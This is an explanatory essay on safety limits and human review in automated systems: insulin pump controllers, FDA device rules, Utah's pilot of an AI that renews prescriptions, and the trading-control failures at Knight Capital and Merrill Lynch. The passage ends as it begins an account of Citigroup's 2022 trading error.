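People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body take sugar out of the blood, so they have to supply it day and night. An automated insulin pump usually doses from the readings of a single sensor, as MCAS relied on a single sensor on the 737 MAX. Too much insulin can leave a person unconscious within hours, and nobody can remove a dose once it is under the skin. The pump therefore has limits on how much it may deliver.

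Renewing a prescription is slower and usually less dangerous than setting an insulin dose, but US law reserves the decision for licensed people. In October 2025, Utah agreed to waive its own version of that rule for one company's software, and at first relied on physicians to check every renewal.

### How the pump decides

A sensor under the skin estimates the level of glucose, or blood sugar, every five minutes and sends the reading to a controller in the pump or on a phone. The controller predicts future glucose levels and adjusts the pump's background flow of insulin. Control-IQ, a controller made by the US company Tandem Diabetes Care, predicts levels 30 minutes ahead. The table gives its standard thresholds in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Doctors usually want patients' glucose to stay between 70 and 180.

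| Glucose predicted in 30 minutes | What the controller does |
|---|---|
| Above 180 mg/dL | Raises the background flow and may give an extra dose, at most once an hour |
| 160 to 180 | Raises the background flow |
| 112.5 to 160 | Keeps the flow that the user has programmed |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduces the flow |
| Below 70 | Stops the flow |

The extra dose is 60% of the correction that the pump's calculator would suggest, and never more than 6 units. The controller can therefore give less correction insulin on its own than the user can.

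Injected insulin acts too slowly for the controller to catch up after a meal, so users still enter what they are about to eat. Suppose someone plans to eat 60 g of carbohydrate, needs one unit of insulin for every 10 g, and has a glucose level of 200 against a target of 110. Each unit lowers this person's glucose by 45 mg/dL. An earlier dose is still working, with 1.5 units left. (If 3 units wear off evenly over five hours, half remain after two and a half. Real pumps use a curve.) The calculator suggests:

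60/10 + (200 − 110)/45 − 1.5 = 6 + 2 − 1.5 = 6.5 units

If the user has set the largest single dose at 5 units, the pump will not deliver 6.5. On these figures, the missing 1.5 units would leave glucose at about 177 mg/dL after the meal, still inside the usual range. Giving 1.5 units too many would be much worse. If the calculator did not account for the insulin still active and gave 8 units, glucose would fall to about 43 mg/dL, low enough to cause confusion or a seizure. It therefore makes sense for the cap to restrict only large doses.

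The cap protects against slips more than against determined users. Someone who wants the full amount can take 5 units and then ask for another 1.5, or raise the cap in the settings.

### One sensor and a temporary safe state

The function that stops insulin before a predicted low uses the same sensor as the function that adds insulin when glucose is high. If the sensor reads 60 mg/dL too high, the controller may give too much insulin and also fail to stop in time. One sensor fault can therefore defeat both functions, as one fault defeated the three alarms on Tank 912 at Buncefield. The dose cap and the deduction for active insulin do not depend on the sensor, and the user can check a suspicious reading by testing a drop of blood.

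Stopping the pump is safe for only a few hours. Pumps hold fast-acting insulin, so a person whose pump stops has no slower insulin in reserve. Acids can then build up in the blood, a condition called ketoacidosis, which can kill. For this reason, when Control-IQ loses the sensor's signal for long, it returns to the background flow that the user programmed instead of stopping the pump.

The best-known trial of Control-IQ appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. Brown and colleagues randomly assigned 112 people to use the automated system and 56 to use a sensor and a pump without it for six months. All were aged 14 or over. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 rose from 61% to 71% in the automated group and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day. The automated group also spent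 about 13 minutes less per day below 70.

Nobody in either group had severe low blood sugar, but one person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis after a fault in the equipment that carries insulin into the body. The trial is good evidence of everyday benefit, but it is weak evidence about rare harm because the automated group accumulated only about 56 years of use. A rate of one severe low every 19 years of use would still have been compatible with the result.

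### A decimal point that passed the limits

In 2023 the US company Insulet recalled the Android phone app for its Omnipod 5 pump. If a user changed a suggested dose and typed a decimal point first, the app did not record the point, so someone who entered ".5" for half a unit would get 5 units. Users could fix the problem by updating the app.

For the person in the example above, the extra 4.5 units could lower glucose by about 200 mg/dL. A 5-unit cap would not have stopped the dose, and 5 units is an ordinary amount for a meal. The controller could stop the background flow, but if that flow were one unit an hour, it would take four and a half hours to withhold as much insulin as the error added. Insulet advised users to type a zero before the decimal point and to check the amount before confirming it.

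A tighter cap would catch more of these errors but also block more doses for real meals. A check on how far the dose differs from the calculator's suggestion might work better, but it would miss small errors, such as when the calculator suggests 4 units and the user appears to want 5. The app could store the exact keys the user pressed and refuse any entry it could not read unambiguously, which would have caught this fault at any dose.

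### What the FDA requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates pumps, sensors and controllers as medical devices. In 2018 and 2019 it created a category for each, so that patients could combine parts from different makers without the agency having to approve every combination from scratch. Devices in each category must meet special controls, which are requirements specific to that type of device.

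Some of the requirements for sensors are numerical. The maker must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% of readings below 70 mg/dL fall within 15 mg/dL of a laboratory measurement. In the tests, the sensor may never read above 180 mg/dL when the true value is below 70. That error would be the most dangerous one for a controller, because the controller would give more insulin to someone whose blood sugar is already low.

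A pump that accepts commands from another company's controller must keep treatment safe when the connection drops and after it returns, and must record critical events. The controller's maker has to supply clinical evidence and study how people use the device, including the mistakes they make. A fault in any part can harm the patient, so the companies also need to arrange to share reports of problems.

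Changing a device's software after approval can leave its safety assessment out of date, as happened when Boeing expanded MCAS without updating its assessment. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each one must pass, and the risks. A pump maker might plan to retrain its prediction model every year and release the new version only if simulated patients spend no more time with glucose below 70 mg/dL than before. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make changes that follow it without a new application, but other changes may need one.

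This saves companies time and gets improvements to patients sooner, but the FDA approves the test, not each result. If the simulated patients do not include pregnant women, for example, a new version can pass the test and still be worse for them.

### Utah's waiver for prescription renewals

Doctronic, a New York-based company, offers a medical chatbot and video visits with doctors. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement* (2026), a signed contract despite its title, lets the company's software renew prescriptions. The state's licensing division agreed that for 12 months it would not enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against the software. It gave similar relief to clinicians who are named on the renewals but have no contact with the patient. Patients kept their right to sue, and the state can end the arrangement at any time for any reason.

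A patient first proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The software compares the photograph with records from Surescripts, a network that holds US pharmacies' dispensing histories, and sends the case to a physician if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. It then asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. The service costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a blog post on the pilot.

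The contract's original list had 192 entries, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants and vitamins. It left out controlled substances, injectable drugs (including insulin) and short courses of antibiotics. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the pilot excludes pain drugs, but the list contains ibuprofen, naproxen and several others, so the exclusion can only apply to stronger ones.

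The list works as a hard execution limit if software outside the language model enforces it. Escalation is weaker because the system that recommends renewals must also identify the cases that are too difficult for it. Pharmacists provide a more independent check, since they can see that a renewal came from an AI system and refer it to a Doctronic physician. Patients can also ask for a physician at any point.

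### The first 250 renewals

Under the original contract, physicians would review renewals for the first 250 patients before any went to a pharmacy. They would review renewals for the next 1,000 patients after they went to a pharmacy, and then only 5 to 10% of renewals each month. The state later tightened the first stage. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions before it can move to the next stage, and the office must approve the move.

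The change matters because a batch of 250 cases can easily contain no rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 would seriously harm someone, the chance that the batch includes at least one such case is 22%. If the groups are the nine classes of medicine on the original list, 250 cases in each makes 2,250, and the chance rises to about 89%, though the reviewers would still have to recognise the error.

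TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. The software escalated the remaining 28% of cases, and physicians thought 31% of those escalations were overcautious.

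For every 1,000 cases, that means 655 renewals that a physician would also have approved and 65 that needed further review. Of the 280 escalations, 193 were justified and 87 were not. Software and physician agreed in about 85% of cases. Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement and no adverse events, but Nonalgorithmic notes that these are the company's own figures.

The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made from January to September 2026, according to company data that journalists obtained from the state. That is about a quarter, far below the 72% it recommended for renewal in the earlier results. The two figures probably measure different things. Many requests may have ended before the software reached a recommendation, because the drug was not on the list or the patient gave up.

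The contract names the rate of agreement with physicians as a benchmark but sets no pass mark. Later contracts are stricter. In October 2026 Utah announced a pilot with Nolla Health, whose app scores acne from photographs and writes first-time prescriptions for creams and gels. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that, before it can advance, the app must agree with physicians in at least 95% of cases, which Doctronic's 91% would not meet, and must identify every patient for whom the drug is unsuitable. Physicians check prescriptions for Nolla's first 100 patients before release and those for the next 400 in weekly reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). This may be enough for a product with mild side effects, but even if the first 100 cases show no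 errors, the true failure rate could still be about 3%.

Two other companies joined the programme at the same time. August AI will renew prescriptions for about 148 drugs, and Expect Fitness will plan pelvic-floor exercises for women, with physical therapists reviewing the plans at first. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that outside evaluators will assess the products, which should reduce the state's dependence on companies' own numbers.

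### What the physicians objected to

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, which they had learned of only after the contract was in place. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, in which a doctor may adjust a dose, notice a side effect or find that a drug no longer works. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who comes in for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash. The clinician then has to work out whether the medicine caused it.

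The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before release, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They also offered to share data with the board and consult it on later proposals. The physician review answered the concern about April, but the concern about what would follow remained because the pilot's purpose was to remove that review.

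Two weeks later, the state took up several of the physicians' points. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy conceded that a dispensing history shows what a patient collected but not what has happened to them since. For instance, it leaves out the kidney tests that matter for metformin, a common diabetes drug. The office also accepted that this gap matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats.

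The office still decided against requiring a full medical record for every renewal. Emergency doctors and telehealth services often prescribe without one, and about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict requirement would shut out many of the people the service might help most. The office proposed that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, and that it record the reason if they decline.

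The comparison with other services is fair but limited, because an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them. The office acknowledged both differences. It also argued that the list already excluded drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring, yet the same memorandum proposed recent blood tests for patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list.

The memorandum proposed questions about bleeding before every renewal of the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, with any worrying answer sent to a physician. The first supply would last only 30 days, with a physician's visit at about day 90. The office also proposed dropping flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and the state has since removed it along with butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets. Rules for particular drugs are more useful here than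 a general instruction to escalate difficult cases, because software outside the model can check definite rules.

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in an early update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to deceive the system, but the office believed that hard stops would still prevent the software from issuing controlled drugs. Physicians were approving every renewal at that stage, so the lack of reported serious incidents was weak evidence of how the software would perform alone.

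### Approving a device and replacing a signature

The FDA assesses whether an insulin controller performs well enough for its intended use, and a licensing board considers whether a person has the training and character to exercise judgement. Doctronic's software has been through neither process. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI policy office, told Politico that there were now devices, if that was the right word, "that are purporting to practice medicine".

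| | Insulin controller | Doctronic's renewals |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | FDA decision on the device before sale | Contract with two Utah agencies for 12 months |
| Evidence beforehand | Clinical and technical data for the intended use | A company study of 500 urgent-care cases, and experts' review of the proposal |
| Limit on each action | Dose caps, a deduction for active insulin, suspension before a low | A drug list, fixed supply lengths, escalation |
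| Human check | The user, mainly at meals | A physician at first, later on a sample; a pharmacist throughout |
| Software changes | New application unless the change is minor or an approved plan covers it | No equivalent plan in the contract |

In the 500-case study, the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, although its leading diagnosis matched in only 81%. Both of Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors, and the patients had sought urgent care, not renewals of long-term medicines. A pump maker, by contrast, could not rely on results from a different task to show that its controller doses safely.

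Doctronic also proposes to use clinical outcomes in further training. Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warned in *JAMA Health Forum* that companies may change a tool considerably after its first approval without facing the same scrutiny again. TechTarget, which reports her commentary, also cites Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who wants a licensing system for clinical AI. A licence could set tests and allow suspension, as it does for doctors, but a doctor's licence assumes that the person practising is the one who passed the examination. Because software can change after approval, it would also need something like the FDA's change plans.

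Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that neither state nor federal law allows AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own rules, but its contract cannot waive federal law, so the pilot depends partly on the FDA continuing not to intervene. The agency has signalled that it does not plan to.

A licensed physician's name still appears on each renewal. According to the state's FAQ, that physician is the accountable practitioner and licensing standards are unchanged. In the contract, however, the licensing division agreed not to discipline physicians who only lend their names to the software's renewals. Once renewals are no longer reviewed before release, the name still identifies someone to call or sue, but it no longer means that the physician judged the patient's case.

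Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance that holds the AI to a physician's standard, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The original contract did not mention such insurance, but the state's FAQ now says participants must either have it or insure themselves. If a company insures itself, compensation for an injured patient depends on the company's finances.

In its terms of service, Doctronic disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the state proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals, and it now says in its FAQ that companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Patients hurt by an insulin pump can usually claim against the maker for a defective product, in many places under strict liability, but those hurt by a bad renewal may first have to establish whether the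 software legally counts as a product or a practitioner.

### When refusing does the harm

Every needless escalation delays a patient's medicine. Medical Economics (2026) gives the example of someone who runs out of blood pressure pills, waits three weeks for an appointment and skips doses, which raises the risk of a stroke or heart attack. Utah's memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with 125,000 US deaths a year. Easier renewals would prevent only some of these deaths, since people also miss doses because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness. The state had no robust evidence of benefit when it published its early update.

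In the five-month results, releasing the software's recommended renewals without review would have spared 655 patients a wait for every 1,000 cases, but it would also have sent out 65 prescriptions that a physician wanted to look into. As a rough guide, that is worthwhile only if the average harm from those 65 would be less than about ten times the harm of a delay. Both harms are small for an allergy tablet, but either can be fatal with apixaban, because a patient who stops suddenly may have a stroke and one who continues while bleeding may die.

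When renewal software is uncertain and the patient is about to run out of medicine, its safe state could be to authorize a short supply while a physician checks the case. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the amount last supplied. The software would still have to refuse if the patient reported bleeding or another sign that the medicine was causing harm.

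Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers' software may not itself deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, must make those decisions. The law does not restrict automated approvals. Insurers must also ensure that the software considers the patient's own history and circumstances and does not rely solely on group data.

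Software can still help an insurer approve requests quickly. If an insurer receives a million requests and would approve 90% of them, clinicians need to examine only the 100,000 it might refuse. The review requirement covers the decisions in which the insurer saves money and the patient may lose treatment, but it achieves little if clinicians sign refusals without reading them.

Which outcome needs a limit depends on the decision. An insulin pump's cap blocks large doses because too much insulin is the more immediate danger. In Utah's later stages, the software can approve a renewal alone but sends doubtful cases to a physician, much as an insurer's software does in California. This arrangement gives less protection for prescriptions than for insurance because approving a prescription can injure the patient directly.

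SB 1120 also does not require a clinician to make the decision when an insurer rejects a claim because the policy does not cover the treatment at all.

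## Share trading without a final check: Knight Capital, 2012

Nobody can read share orders that leave a computer at 1,000 a second, so US rules require brokers to run automated checks on orders before they reach an exchange. On 1 August 2012, about a year after these rules took effect, a fault in the last program that the broker Knight Capital's orders passed through left it with billions of dollars of unwanted positions in 45 minutes. Knight had no adequate check on that program, and it lost more than $460 million on the positions.

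### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. Investment funds normally trade on an exchange through a broker. By 2010 some brokers were letting large customers send orders to the exchange under the broker's identification code, bypassing the broker's systems. Traders called this "naked" access if nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange. The broker was legally responsible for the trades but might not know about them.

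When it adopted the rule, the SEC (2010) calculated that a faulty program sending 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, could place $720 million of orders in two minutes. Some brokers had taken their customers' word that the customers had controls to prevent this.

The rule requires controls "reasonably designed" to stop two kinds of order before they enter the market. The first would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold. The second looks like a mistake because of its price or size, or because it duplicates another order. Brokers must look for mistakes both in single orders and across orders placed over a short period, so splitting a large error into small orders should not get it past the checks. Further controls must block trading that the law forbids and keep unauthorised people out of the system.

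The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks. It may hand some of them to a customer only if the customer is also a registered broker and is better placed to perform them. The SEC later penalised Latour Trading, a high-frequency trading firm, partly over this requirement. According to JD Supra, employees of an affiliate, Tower Research, had changed code that Latour's trading system used. Latour therefore no longer had exclusive control of its checks, even though the two firms were related.

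At least once a year, the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The broker chooses its own limits, since the SEC did not set them, and must be able to defend them as reasonable. A petrol tank's trip, by contrast, must meet a stated probability of failure.

### The server that kept the old code

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012. Its order router, SMARS, took each customer order (the parent order) and sent smaller child orders to exchanges until they had filled the parent. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a router function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

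While Power Peg was in use, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely if activated.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. The flag would make a server with the new code use the exchange's programme, but it would start Power Peg on a server with only the old code.

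Knight began copying the new code to the router's eight servers on 27 July, but a technician missed one of them. Knight did not have a second technician check the work, and it had no written procedure requiring a second check.

At about 08:01 on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 09:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. The router would start trading at 09:30 whether or not anyone had opened the emails, whereas even a soft block requires somebody to choose whether to continue.

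### Forty-five minutes of trading

Seven servers handled the morning's orders correctly. The eighth received orders with the reused flag, started Power Peg and kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this information to the router.

Knight turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling over 397 million shares. That is nearly 19,000 trades per customer order, with an average of about 100 shares per trade.

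Knight's technology staff tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Power Peg was still present on those servers too, so more customer orders activated it and the problem got worse.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during those 45 minutes, and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and others got better ones.

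### The checks that were missing or did not apply

Knight's checks for erroneous orders were in the systems that handled orders before the router. The 212 customer orders were genuine, so there was no reason for those checks to reject them. The router then created millions of new orders after the last adequate check.

The SEC suggested a control that compares the orders leaving the router with those entering it. One simple version would allow a child order only if:

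shares already traded + shares in outstanding child orders + shares in the new order ≤ shares the customer wants

If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router sends orders for 100 at a time, this check refuses the eleventh order. Power Peg's old counter had done much the same job, but it was part of the router's code, so a change to that code could disable it. A separate program between the router and the exchange, with its own count, would have stopped the extra orders whatever was wrong inside the router.

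Knight also had a price cap, which kept the limit price of a purchase within 9.5% of the best price on offer when the router received the parent order, and did the same in reverse for sales. The cap didn't apply to orders received before the market opened and meant for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of this kind. Even if it had applied, prices in most of the 154 stocks probably didn't move far enough to reach it.

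The surplus trades went into the 33 Account, which temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position, the total of purchases and short sales, but had not linked the account to any automated control, so the limit could not stop an order. Knight had no firm-wide capital threshold that could stop one either. The account also held positions from other sources, which made it harder for staff to work out where the new ones were coming from.

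Senior staff saw the 33 Account filling up when the market opened. They were watching PMON, Knight's main risk monitor, which showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. Its figures also fell behind when trading was heavy. The control room at Buncefield had also depended on someone noticing a number on a screen.

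Because there was no automatic stop, someone had to decide to disconnect the router. Knight had no procedure for when staff should do so, and nobody disconnected it in time.

Knight had missed an earlier chance to find these gaps. In October 2011, after a weekend disaster recovery test, one desk mistakenly kept using the test data to generate prices when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not broadly review what would stop erroneous orders from its other systems.

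Its compliance reviews were similarly narrow. Staff listed the controls Knight already had and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router failed. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate saying that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, when he should have certified that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error but still treated it as a violation.

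Knight agreed to a $12 million penalty in October 2013, without admitting or denying the findings, and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC (2013) called this its first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what the fault had cost Knight. The SEC's announcement mentioned no compensation for traders who had received worse prices.

### How soon a working limit would have stopped the orders

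Knight's unwanted purchases and short sales totaled $6.65 billion. If they grew at an even rate over the 45 minutes, that was about $148 million a minute, or $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the 33 Account would have reached its $2 million limit in about one second.

The table applies the same loss rate, about 7%, to higher limits, on the assumption that Knight would have lost the same share of a smaller position.

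| Limit that stops further orders | Time to reach it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $20 million | 8 seconds | $1.4 million |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The positions probably grew more slowly than average at first, because only one server was faulty until staff removed the new code from the others. If the starting rate was a tenth of the average, the account would have taken eight seconds to reach $2 million. The loss at each limit would be the same, because it depends on the size of the position and not on how long it took to build. The 7% figure is likely too high for the lower limits, because a small position is easier to sell without moving the price.

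A limit that counts only completed trades also acts late. At $2.5 million a second, half a second's worth of orders in transit to the exchange would add more than $1 million after the account had reached its limit. Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but those limits did not count outstanding orders. A safer limit counts every outstanding order as if it had already traded.

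The limit also has to apply only to the faulty system. Shutting down all of Knight's trading would have left the firm unable to sell the shares it had just bought by mistake, while their prices kept moving. A better response would have been to block new orders from the router, cancel its outstanding ones and let traders reduce the positions through another system.

### Limits set too high: Merrill Lynch

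Merrill Lynch, part of Bank of America, had the hard blocks that Knight lacked, but many were set too high to stop anything. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports that the firm's erroneous orders disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014.

Merrill allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded only about 79,000 shares a day, so one order could equal more than 60 days of normal trading. Some trading strategies had limits as high as 25 million shares, which Merrill cut to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating.

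According to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, Merrill Lynch used four controls, which were limits on the number of shares and the value of each order, a price check and a check for duplicates. In September 2012 a customer wanted to trade 200,000 shares of Tyco International over a day, but a Merrill trader sent the whole order for immediate execution. The price rose 4% in less than two seconds. In April 2013 Merrill used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99% in less than two seconds. Even a limit of 5 million shares per order would have been more than ten times the size of either order.

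A limit of 50,000 shares would have blocked both orders. But the Tyco customer wanted 200,000 shares, and the mistake was to send the whole order at once. The limit therefore has to apply to the amount sent to the market at one time, so that a large order can still go through in pieces. It also has to depend on how much the stock trades. A cap of 5% of average daily volume would allow about 4,000 shares in the stock that traded 79,000 a day, and 500,000 in one that traded 10 million.

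Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares, so a cap on the size of a single order would not have saved it. Knight needed a limit on the running total, while Merrill needed a tighter limit on each order. The rule covers both cases because it requires checks for errors order by order and over a short period.

SEC Actions reports that senior managers of Merrill's business units chose many of the thresholds. These managers had a reason to set the limits high, because blocking a good order immediately loses business for their unit, while a bad order may mostly hurt other traders. Merrill's periodic reviews confirmed that the controls worked as configured but never considered whether the thresholds were effective. A firm can test this by running its past orders, including known mistakes, through the limits. If the limits would have let every mistake through, they are too high.

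Merrill agreed to pay the SEC $12.5 million without admitting or denying the findings. Stock exchanges fined it another $3 million and, according to Markets Media, found that some trading desks had missed the July 2011 deadline for a check on prices. Lofchie's *SEC Settles Charges with Firm for Market Access Rule Violations* adds that Merrill had not established the required controls for fixed-income securities such as bonds. The combined $15.5 million, reported in Fortune's *Bank of America Has to Pay $15.5 Million for Causing ‘Mini-Flash Crashes’* (2016), comes to about $1 million for each disruption.

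The SEC's part was the largest penalty under the rule at that time, slightly above Knight's. Goldman Sachs had paid $7 million, Latour $5 million, Morgan Stanley $4 million and Wedbush $2.44 million.

### What regulators look for in 2025 and 2026

Many of the faults at Knight and Merrill still occur. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers, checks whether they comply with the market access rule. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) describes firms that set unreasonable thresholds or could not show why they had chosen them. Some left certain order types out of their price checks, as Knight had done with orders for the opening auction. Others ran several separate control systems without considering their customers' activity across all of them.

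FINRA also found that some firms temporarily raised a customer's credit limit for a large trade without requiring approval or making sure the limit was lowered afterwards. The limit can then stay too high for months, much as a bypassed trip can leave a tank unprotected. Some firms also let an exchange or another trading venue set their thresholds, which breaks the requirement for direct and exclusive control. FINRA's report shows that these faults persist, but not how many firms had each one.

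Its examples of good practice include hard blocks on bond orders that would breach a threshold, and regular tests that hard blocks trigger. It also suggests monitoring the combined price effect when a broker sends many child orders in a short time. Such monitoring might have drawn attention to Knight's router. For soft blocks, FINRA recommends written instructions and a separate review of the reasons staff give for releasing an order.

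FINRA applies the same rules to AI as to any other technology. This works well for checks before a trade. If Knight had replaced its router with an AI agent, the same comparison of outgoing and incoming orders would still have caught the surplus.

FINRA suggests that firms consider how to record what an AI agent does, where a person should oversee it, and how to restrict its actions. These suggestions create no new requirements. Most firms are not yet close to letting language models trade. FINRA found that its members most commonly used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them.

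The SEC (2026) published its examination priorities for the 2027 fiscal year on 23 October. National Law Review's *When the Call Is Coming From Inside the Machine* reports that examiners will review how firms monitor the AI they use in trading and other functions. The priorities refer to "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a change federal agencies have adopted under an executive order. National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities* notes that the legal standards have not changed.

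No separate rule for AI seems likely soon. WilmerHale's *SEC 2027 Exam Priorities* (2026) says examiners want to know whether firms using generative AI meet their existing "technology-neutral" obligations. The SEC proposed a rule on firms' use of predictive data analytics in 2023 but withdrew it in 2025, according to Proskauer's *A “Super Intelligent” SEC Examination?* (2026). Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, told a conference in October 2026 that firms' obligations "don't change because of AI". IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI* reports that he nevertheless expected firms to have a greater need for people who are accountable for the results as systems act more autonomously.

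The existing limits on price, size and credit can stop a plainly wrong order, but they could miss an AI agent that manipulates a market with orders that each look normal. Brokers have to look for such manipulation after the trades, and some of the firms FINRA examined had failed to do so.

### Speed against protection

Every check before a trade takes time. The SEC acknowledged in 2010 that customers valued direct routes to the market partly for their speed, and that some orders already travelled in microseconds. A firm racing others to the same price may lose if its order arrives a few microseconds late, though someone buying shares for a pension would not notice the delay.

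This difference is a good reason to make the checks compulsory. A broker that adds a check on its own may lose its fastest customers to rivals without one. If every broker has to run a check, they all lose some speed and none gains by going without, although firms with better engineering still have an advantage. The delay also need not limit how many orders a broker can handle. At an assumed ten microseconds per order, a single check could process 100,000 orders a second, while Knight's runaway router averaged about 1,500 trades a second.

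Wrongly stopping good orders can cost much more than the delay. Suppose each mistaken halt of the router costs a broker $1 million in lost business, and a failure like Knight's happens once in five years. If the $2 million limit on the 33 Account caused a mistaken halt every trading day, the broker would lose about $1.26 billion over the five years to avoid a $460 million loss. A $100 million limit that caused one mistaken halt a year would cost $5 million over the same period and save about $453 million. On these assumptions, a much looser limit is the better choice, as long as it is connected to something that can stop the orders.

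Merrill's limits were so loose that they rarely stopped any order. The SEC penalized the firm for leaving them that way, but did so more than two years after the last of the 15 disruptions.

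## Share trading with warnings that could be dismissed: Citigroup, 2022

Unlike Knight Capital, Citigroup's London trading arm had checks that could stop an order before it reached the market. On 2 May 2022, one of its traders meant to sell $58 million of European shares but created orders worth $444 billion. Hard blocks stopped more than half of that amount. The trader dismissed the warnings about the rest, and Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the error and cancelled the remaining orders.

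Two UK regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms behave in financial markets, and its *Final Notice* (2024) traces the orders almost minute by minute. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms, also covers four years of earlier problems with Citigroup's controls.

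### A value typed into the quantity field

That morning, a public holiday in the UK, Citigroup received a request to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a world share index. To offset part of the risk, the trader planned to sell a basket of European shares (a group of orders sent together). The order system let traders enter a basket's size in dollars or in units of the index. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created 349 orders across 13 countries, worth $444 billion in total.

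The trader did check the size. The field they looked at normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price, but the price feed was down and the system used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, which was close to what the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total. Leaving the field empty would have been safer, because the wrong number looked plausible.

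### What each control stopped

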